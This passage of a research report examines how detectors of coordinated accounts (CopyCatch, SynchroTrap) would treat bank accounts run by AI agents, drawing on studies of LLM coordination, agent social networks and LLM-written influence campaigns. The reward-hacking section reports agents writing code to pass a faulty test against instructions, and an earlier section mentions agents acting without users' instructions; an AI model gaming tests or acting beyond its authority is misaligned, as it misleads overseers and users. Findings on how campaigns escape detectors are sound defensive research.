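The simplest models did best at finding the operations, even though they treated daily routines and reactions to news as signs of coordination. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the labeled operations did little to imitate ordinary users' timing, perhaps because platforms mostly catch operations that don't. Simple models may therefore be good enough to rank suspects, but they make chance matches look rarer than they are. When the researchers combined all kinds of action, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the group they found belonged to the operation, depending on the null model.

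Very active accounts need a different comparison from quiet ones. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, compared the hashtags that accounts used in data on a Cuban operation. When they assigned hashtags at random, weighted by popularity, two accounts with ten uses each typically had a similarity of about 0.2, while two with 500 uses each had a similarity above 0.9. A fixed threshold would have treated two of the real pairs alike, since both had a similarity of about 0.74. But under random assignment, the chance of a similarity that high was below 1% for the quieter pair and above 90% for the busier one.

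Researchers can also compare suspected accounts with real accounts that nobody suspects. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, concluded that thirteen states had coordinated their campaigns on Twitter. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* reexamined some of the relationships between these states, using control accounts that had posted the same hashtags, and found none that was statistically significant. Its controls covered only some of the states, so it doesn't refute the whole claim.

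### Why unrelated people act together

Paydays synchronize people who have little money to spare. *Cash and Cognition* (2025) reports that about 75% of households receiving a Brazilian cash benefit withdraw it on the day it arrives, and more than 85% do so within three days. The payment date depends on an identification number, so unrelated households with the same date will tend to withdraw money on the same days month after month.

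Scheduled payments remove even the small differences between people's habits. With a British Direct Debit, the biller collects the money, so the customer doesn't choose when it moves. Pay.UK's *Direct Debit hits record 5 billion transactions in 2025* reports 5 billion of these payments that year, for rent, energy, council tax and other regular bills. Many fall on the same day. Finextra's *Bacs busts 100 million payments a day mark* reports 91 million on July 31, 2015. Credit Connect's *Pay UK’s Bacs payments figures hit record high* gives a daily record of 123 million payments in November 2018, including wages and benefits. That is more than a fifth of the 580 million processed in all of August, a record month.

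A bank can leave Direct Debits out of a lockstep search because its records identify them. Standing orders, which the bank sends automatically on dates the customer chose, are harder to exclude because a controller could use them too. *Payment Statistics March 2026* (2026) reports 35 million standing orders in that month.

Accounts that copy the same trader move together more closely than most fraudulent accounts do. *When Influence Misleads* (2025) describes how customers of the trading platform eToro can choose another trader and have all of that person's future trades copied automatically in their own accounts. *Prospect Theory for Online Financial Trading* (2014) found that such trades made up 67.6% of the total in older data from a platform with about 3 million accounts. eToro (2025) extended its copying service to the United States in October 2025 and says that millions of people use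 it worldwide. Even delayed copies can look like lockstep. In ten sample trades on a prediction market, *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) found delays of 46 to 188 seconds between the original trade and the copy, well within a one-hour window.

A lockstep method that identified these accounts as having one controller would be partly right, because one trader decides what all of them buy. But their owners agreed to this and can stop at any time, and the method can't detect that consent. The same problem would arise with customers of one AI assistant.

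Large investors can move together without copying anyone. *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing* (Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone, 2026) estimates that funds that regularly restore a fixed mix of assets, including pension funds and university endowments, manage about $20 trillion. Suppose a fund wants 60% stocks and 40% bonds and starts with $60 and $40. If stocks rise by 10%, they are worth $66 out of $106, and the fund has to sell $2.40 of them to return to 60%. Every fund with the same target has the same reason to sell. Some rebalance on fixed dates and others when the mix has drifted too far. The paper found that when stocks are above their target share, these sales lower stock returns by 0.17 percentage points over the next day.

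Shared IP addresses create false links between people who act independently. Many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address because they don't have enough addresses, especially in Africa and parts of Asia. Giotsas and Fayed studied these shared addresses at the internet company Cloudflare in *One IP address, many users*. Websites limited traffic from them three times as often as traffic from other addresses, even though bots sent a smaller share of the requests from shared addresses, averaging 7% compared with 13.1%. Cloudflare trained a classifier to recognize shared addresses, so a platform could give less weight to logins from them.

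### A detector that flagged Congress

News and political events synchronize people who have common interests. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested whether a detector could tell such people apart from state-backed campaigns. They collected tweets from ten campaigns and four groups of genuine accounts: 527 belonging to members of the US Congress, 568 to members of the UK Parliament, 818 to academics and 543 chosen at random.

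For each group and day, they linked accounts that had shared the same text, hashtag or web link, mentioned the same user, or retweeted the same accounts within a minute of each other. They also linked accounts that retweeted others in the group at any time. They then used a classifier to assess the group from the size and shape of these networks, without using the tweets' topics.

| Weekly test | Precision | Recall |
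|---|---|---|
| Groups seen in training | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| New groups, one campaign per three genuine groups | 60.2% | 87.7% |
| New groups, one campaign per nine genuine groups | 28.3% | 71.5% |

The first result shows how well the classifier recognized groups that were in its training data. With new groups, many of its alarms were false, and precision fell further when campaigns were rarer. The classifier was also trained on fewer campaigns in the last test, so rarity doesn't explain the whole decline.

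Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the detector most often mistook a genuine group for a campaign. They could identify the cause on three of those days, when Congress was reacting to the State of the Union address or to the president's declaration of a national emergency, or Parliament was marking Remembrance Sunday. The other seven days had relatively little coordinated activity and no obvious trigger, so a bank or platform couldn't prevent all such errors by ignoring days with major news.

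### How rare false alarms have to be

Suppose one controller runs 2,000 of a bank's 10 million accounts. A method with 80% recall flags 1,600 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,998,000 innocent accounts. Its precision is then 1,600 out of about 11,600, or about 14%.

To reach 99% precision, the method could flag only about 16 innocent accounts, a false positive rate of about 1.6 in a million. Even if errors were independent, the bank would have to run the method on about 1.9 million accounts it knew to be innocent, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

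Lockstep detection flags whole groups, so its errors are not independent. One mistaken group of 20 colleagues or fans would exceed the allowance of 16. The false positive rate could be close to zero for months and then jump when a popular event brings thousands of people to the same payees. A test therefore has to cover many events as well as many accounts.

### What larger groups and more matches cost

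Facebook reduced such errors in SynchroTrap by ignoring groups of fewer than 200 accounts. This would work well at the bank where everyone pays within ten hours of payday, because an average of 100 customers share each combination of five one-hour slots, and the chance that 200 or more share a particular combination is negligible. Requiring seven shared billers would also work. There would then be 10 million combinations, as many as there are customers, and even a group of 20 would almost never form by chance.

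But extra matches add this much evidence only if they are independent. Some people pay all their monthly bills within a few minutes. If every customer did this at a random time within the ten hours, about a million would share each one-hour slot, however many billers the method checked. Standing orders have a similar effect over time. Two customers who pay rent on the first of the month will match twelve times a year, but the last eleven matches add almost no evidence. A match at a time that neither account normally uses is more informative.

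Requiring a minimum number of accounts and a minimum number of shared payees also reduces recall. Suppose the 2,000 controlled accounts form four groups of 250, ten of 50 and fifty of 10. A minimum of 20 accounts limits recall to 75%, and a minimum of 200 limits it to 50%. If each account independently follows its group at 90% of the payees, 59% of the accounts match at all of five payees, but only 35% match at all of ten. Allowing one miss in ten, as CopyCatch's near cores can, raises the 35% to 74%.

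Requiring a minimum level of activity can exclude many of the accounts a detector is meant to find. Silva and colleagues analyzed only accounts with at least ten relevant posts of one kind and at least ten different hashtags, links or retweeted posts that enough other accounts had also used. Across nine information operations, this removed about 96% of the 142,000 control accounts, but it also removed half of the 9,800 accounts that belonged to the operations, and no later step could recover them.

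Smaller groups need stronger evidence per pair to be detected, according to limits derived by Iannucci and colleagues. They score each pair of accounts as −ln p − 1, where p is the pair's p-value, so the score averages zero for unrelated accounts. In a population of 10,000, the fast algorithms they studied can detect a group of 200 if its pairs have an average score above about 0.36, equivalent to typical p-values of about 0.26. Such weak evidence is enough because the group has almost 20,000 pairs. A group of 20 has only 190 pairs, so its average score must exceed about 5.3, equivalent to p-values of about 0.002. Larger populations also require stronger evidence. In a population of 10 million, the group of 200 would need p-values of about 5 in 100 million. These limits assume that unrelated pairs match independently, but paydays and news events cause many unrelated accounts to act at the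 same time.

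## What would one AI agent's accounts look like to these methods?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as logging in and paying, over many steps with little human direction. Agents already operate some bank accounts, mostly for the people who own them. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on October 22, that major US banks were detecting third-party agents in customers' accounts. The banks had not authorized these agents, but customers had generally given them their usernames and passwords, which most banks forbid. Mills made the same point in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Some agents had also contacted call centers or seemed to act without the user's instructions. One bank executive told Mills that they struggle to distinguish agents authorized by their users from rogue agents that have gained access to accounts. A Morgan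 Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed any rogue agents on its platforms.

Several banks have restricted agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let third-party agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, although customers can still give some providers read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it settles who is liable for payments the agents authorize. On December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' policies on liability for such payments.

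None of these reports describes one agent operating many accounts, and no published study seems to have tested lockstep detection on financial accounts run that way. The closest evidence comes from social platforms, laboratory experiments and simulations.

### Which reasons for acting together remain?

Of the reasons for synchrony that Cao and colleagues and He and Loh gave, only some depend on human labor.

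The biggest change with an AI agent is in the labor needed to run many accounts. A person who runs 500 accounts saves effort by doing the same thing in all of them at once. An agent can give each account its own task and schedule, and the operator pays for extra computing time instead of wages. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) cites analysts' warnings that a handful of operators can now run influence campaigns that once needed teams of writers. Needing less labor removes a reason to work in batches, but the accounts may still act at the same time if one scheduler starts the agent's work on all of them.

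Tracing where accounts get their money should work almost as well when the controller is an AI agent. A new account needs money before it can pay anyone, and if the controller supplies that money, the transfers may lead back to a few sources, as they did among the airdrop wallets. Hijacked accounts are an exception because they already hold their owners' money.

Whether the accounts share payees depends on what they are used for. Accounts that launder the proceeds of one fraud have to send the money somewhere, usually quickly, and the supply of receiving accounts is limited because each still needs an identity check or a recruited holder. Accounts that each collect a sign-up bonus or do a different task don't depend on that supply, even though they have the same controller.

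Shared machines may remain a signal too, but they are weaker evidence than before. An agent that logs in to 500 accounts from one server produces login overlap that SynchroTrap can detect. But a company that offers an AI assistant to the public may also log in to all its customers' accounts from its own servers. A bank that links accounts by internet address would then link thousands of people who have nothing in common except the assistant.

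### Do copies of one model choose alike?

Accounts without a common goal may still act alike because the same or similar models make their decisions. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested this with 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They ran each question 90 times, varying the order of the answers, and evaluated more than 20 models in all. Their measure was based on the probability that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer.

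When told only to pick an answer, the models in the main comparison agreed with one another more than the people did. This condition is closest to the situation of unrelated customers, since nobody asked the respondents to match. When asked to match, the models remained competitive with people in Amsterdam but did clearly worse than people in Nottingham. Models from the same family agreed more than a mixture of families. But some of the models' agreement depended on how the question was presented. With more reasoning, one model often chose the first option in a randomly ordered list, so two copies that received the list in different orders could choose differently.

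In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different prices, trends and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five responses per scenario, then removed the part of its trades explained by the gap between price and value. The remainder was still correlated between models, and more strongly in pairs of more capable ones. Coming from the same provider made no significant difference, though seven models give only 21 pairs to compare. Because averaging removes much of the variation between runs, the result doesn't show how often two copies of one model would place the same trade at the same moment.

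Agents also showed shared preferences in shopping experiments. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), they concentrated their purchases on a few products in some categories and never chose certain brands of stapler. After an update, the purchases of one of Google's Gemini models shifted substantially, and it came to prefer products in the top row of the page instead of the bottom row. A similar update could lead the agents of many unrelated bank customers to pay the same new payee in the same week. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews several findings that agents' demand is more uniform than people's, but describes this evidence as early.

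One way to express such similarity is as a number of independent decision-makers. If N agents have an average correlation of r, they are worth

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4. If that study used the same formula, their average correlation was about 0.68. As N grows, the result approaches 1/r, so additional agents soon add almost no variety.

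Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, applied the formula to a simulated market in which AI agents manage clients' investments. If AI usage is as concentrated as it was among consumers in September 2026, the views of any large number of clients' agents are equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors. If everyone used one provider, his equation would give about 1.7. Both figures assume that 40% of the variation in the agents' views comes from the clients' own circumstances.

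Yet in Kohli's simulation, these shared views mostly moved money from one stock to another. The agents sold together because they shared automatic rules, such as cutting exposure when volatility rose or when a client's losses passed 15%. Diversifying the providers changed the measure of extreme joint selling by only 0.2%. The difference between shared views and shared rules is useful for lockstep detection, which needs accounts to match in both target and time. A common model can explain why accounts choose the same payee, but a common rule or schedule better explains why they pay it in the same hour.

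### Agents that see one another's work

Agents can also become more alike by interacting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. When agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, the rate was 94% among those that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

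Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, all copies of one model. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others, although no common controller had told either group to cheat.

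The convergence had limits. On the networks' second problem, every agent followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, tested in teams, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks involved programming, so the rates can't be applied to payments. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so agents that adopt the same behavior don't necessarily produce the same output.

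The agents running one controller's accounts may well share notes or a memory, and could settle on the same payee without being told to. Agents that belong to unrelated customers could do the same after reading the same website, so lockstep behavior may not mean that the accounts share a controller. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* cites studies in which interacting agents developed shared conventions, and in which autonomous agents reproduced the coordination patterns of real information campaigns without direct human control.

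### Searching for lockstep among AI agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows what lockstep rules find when nearly every account is automated. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) covers 30 days of activity by 11,874 agents. It counts a coordination episode whenever at least five agents commented on or upvoted the same post within ten minutes. This rule resembles CopyCatch with only one shared target. It found 5,479 episodes, about one for every ten posts, averaging nearly nine agents each.

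Many of these episodes were innocent activity linked to the platform's own maintenance accounts. When Mukherjee and colleagues excluded this activity, the number of coordinated posts in their comparison fell from 5,479 to 2,375. They had no verified labels for the remaining posts and acknowledge that coordination can be benign.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applied a measure closer to SynchroTrap's to nine days of Moltbook data and found 160 pairs of agents whose periods of activity had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5. It found some sign of coordination in 3,734 of the 27,269 agents (13.7%), but the 160 pairs include at most 320 agents, so most of the 3,734 must have been flagged for similar names or duplicate content. In the largest operation, agents under 136 names posted the same request to create cryptocurrency tokens a total of 2,411 times.

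Timing was more useful for four accounts that Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, attributes to a single operator. They wrote about a third of all comments in the early data, almost all on one day. On 877 posts where more than one of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The text did not suggest a single operator, because comments from different accounts in the group were less alike than comments from one typical account. Li acknowledges that this could mean several operators or one who deliberately varied the text, and nobody confirmed who ran the accounts.

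A short gap is weaker evidence on Moltbook than it would be among people, because agents respond quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that half of first comments arrived within 16 seconds of the post. Many Moltbook agents also run on OpenClaw, software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. If unrelated agents all woke exactly every four hours, starting at random moments, half of all pairs would wake within an hour of each other in every cycle. If these agents all logged in to a bank from one company's servers, SynchroTrap with a one-hour window would give those pairs a similarity of about 1. As with standing orders, the repeated matches would add almost no evidence beyond the first.

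Real agents are less regular than this. Among those with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as running on a regular schedule and 54.8% as irregular, and he attributes the irregularity to people prompting them. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. Agents can therefore follow their owners' daily routines, which already cause false matches.

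### A test with known members

Antonakaki and Ioannidis come closest to directly testing coordination detectors on accounts run by a language model. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran, then added fictional campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels each, written by a language model. Every day, each channel in a campaign published ten ordinary posts as cover and, in most campaigns, four posts that promoted the campaign's claim. The researchers knew which channels belonged to the campaigns because they had created them.

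They measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen campaign channel higher than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| What the detector compares | Campaigns it found | Campaigns it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Posting in the same two-minute periods | Posts within five minutes of one another: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
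| Identical text within an hour | Copied posts: 1.00 | A separate rewrite for each channel: 0.36–0.53 |
| The same web link within an hour | Posts with a shared link: 1.00 | Posts without one: no better than guessing |
| Similar meaning within six hours | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One a day, vague claims: 0.87–0.94 |

The detectors in the first and third rows have fairly direct equivalents at a bank, because a shared link resembles a shared payee. Each worked when its signal was present and failed when it was absent, even though one language model had written the whole campaign. The detector based on meaning was the most robust, but payment records contain little text for it to compare.

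The 0.87 and 0.94 in the last row also make detection look more accurate than it was. At one campaign post a day, the ten highest-scoring channels included at most one campaign channel on average. For the harder of these campaigns, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign channels also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. Most of the wrongly flagged channels relayed the same sources, and the share flagged ranged from 30% of one political group to none of another. These tests had no more than 195 real channels, so similar error rates at a bank with millions of customers would produce far more false alarms.

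The researchers also ran the campaigns in a simulated Telegram, where the same model wrote for every channel. All the detectors failed there. The meaning-based detector's AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.61, and a threshold that caught 80% of the campaign flagged more than half of the 120 innocent channels. The researchers attribute the failure mainly to the similarity among innocent channels, though campaign channels also published more cover posts in this test. On their measure of shared meaning, a typical innocent channel scored about 40 times higher in the simulation than on the real Telegram.

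Some innocent channels came to resemble the campaign because they had read its posts and restated its claims in their own. In each of two runs, 15 channels did this, and the detector then flagged 11 of them. A controlled group is therefore harder to distinguish from other accounts when those accounts use the same model or respond to what the group does.

### Three groups at one bank

Three invented groups of accounts at one bank illustrate the effect on the two Facebook methods. Suppose CopyCatch requires a group to have at least 20 accounts and five shared payees, with all the group's payments to each payee falling within one hour. Suppose SynchroTrap uses the payee as the constraint object, with a one-hour time window, an overall similarity threshold of 0.5 and a minimum cluster size of 200 accounts. The search covers one week, and for now the accounts make no other payments.

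| | Same payees | Separate tasks | Household bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 500, run by one agent | 500, run by one agent | 10,000 customers of one assistant |
| Payments | The same six payees, each within one hour | No payee in common | The same five billers, on payday morning |
| CopyCatch | Core of 500 accounts and six payees | No core | Core of thousands of accounts and five payees |
| SynchroTrap | Similarity 1, cluster of 500 | Similarity 0, no cluster | One cluster of 10,000 |
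| Result | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged |

The 500 accounts with the same payees are easy to detect because they exceed every threshold, whether a person, a script or an AI agent sends the payments. Neither method would reveal which one sent them.

CopyCatch would still need at least one of its random seeds to be one of the group's payments. If the bank's records for the week hold 30 million payments, 3,000 of them from the group, a search with 5,000 seeds has about a 39% chance of this. Five runs would raise the chance to about 92%. A single run would almost certainly find the 10,000 innocent bill payers, because they make 50,000 payments.

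Suppose the assistant pays each customer's five bills together, at some time between 8 and 11 in the morning. Any one-hour window then contains about 3,300 customers, and CopyCatch can flag them. SynchroTrap links customers who pay within an hour of one another, and these links connect all 10,000 in a chain. A bank that copied Facebook's rule for removing actions would reverse none of the payments, because no payment falls within an hour of everyone else's, but it might still make all 10,000 customers pass a security check. If the assistant paid every bill within the same hour, the rule would no longer protect the payments from being reversed.

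Ordinary use of the accounts changes SynchroTrap's results but not CopyCatch's. If real holders also made four unrelated payments from each of the 500 accounts, the accounts' similarity would fall from 1 to 6/14, or 0.43, and SynchroTrap would drop them. Three unrelated payments per customer would lower the bill payers' similarity to 5/11, or 0.45, and SynchroTrap would drop them too. The threshold therefore separates busy accounts from quiet ones, whether or not they share a controller.

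The accounts with separate tasks form no core at any choice of thresholds, so only links other than payees could connect them. If all 500 received their initial funds from one account in the same hour, SynchroTrap could treat the sender as the constraint object and put them in a single cluster. But a company that pays 500 employees would produce the same cluster. CopyCatch would not flag the accounts, because they share only one sender and it requires at least five shared targets. Logins from one server could also link the accounts, but unrelated users of a popular assistant could share a server too.

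### One controller or one product with many customers?

If the bank has both the 500 accounts with the same payees and the 10,000 bill payers, and flags everyone in both groups, its precision is 500 out of 10,500, or less than 5%. Stricter thresholds don't help much. A minimum group size large enough to exclude the bill payers would also exclude the 500 accounts. Requiring six shared payees instead of five would work this month, but would fail once the bill payers shared a sixth payee.

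Payment times can't show whether the group has a single controller, because they are equally likely under both explanations. The ratio of the two chances in the first section's comparison of odds is therefore about 1. An investigator who thought beforehand that one such group in 100 had a single controller should still think so after seeing the payment times. More accounts, more payees or narrower windows don't change this ratio, as long as the assistant pays as punctually as the controller.

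The payees are more informative. An electricity company has many customers outside the group and typically gives each one a separate reference number. Ten thousand payments in different amounts, each with its own reference, settle separate debts. Payments to six recently opened accounts that only the group pays would be hard to explain this way. A crypto exchange falls between these two cases, because it has many honest customers and the bank may not be able to see whose balance a payment tops up.

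Funding sources and earlier account activity can also help. The bill payers' wages come from many employers, and most of these customers presumably paid the same companies at scattered times before they had an assistant. Accounts that opened within minutes of one another and drew their money from one source have no such history. Hijacked accounts do have real histories, however, so an ordinary history doesn't rule out a controller.

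The bank can ask the account holders, but a reply no longer proves that a person sent it, because some agents have contacted call centers. Bank of America's view is that a human should approve money leaving an account, and those approvals could be better evidence. Approvals from 10,000 customers' own phones would support the innocent explanation, but approvals for 500 accounts from three phones would not. Access through a registered connection would also help, because the bank could record which assistant acted and which customer had consented, which it can't do when an agent logs in with a customer's password.

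The company behind the assistant may have the most direct evidence, since its systems can show whether the instructions came from one user or from thousands. Li recounts, for example, that security researchers at Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 people operated the platform's 1.5 million registered agents. No analysis of posting times had revealed this.

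Sharing an assistant still links the accounts, because its maker decides how it works for every customer. In Kohli's simulation, one compromised provider did about 5.7 times as much damage when clients were concentrated among a few providers as it did in a diversified market. If someone took over the assistant in the example, the 10,000 accounts would suddenly have one controller. Their histories, usual login addresses and synchronized timing could all stay the same, and the first visible difference might be a new payee.
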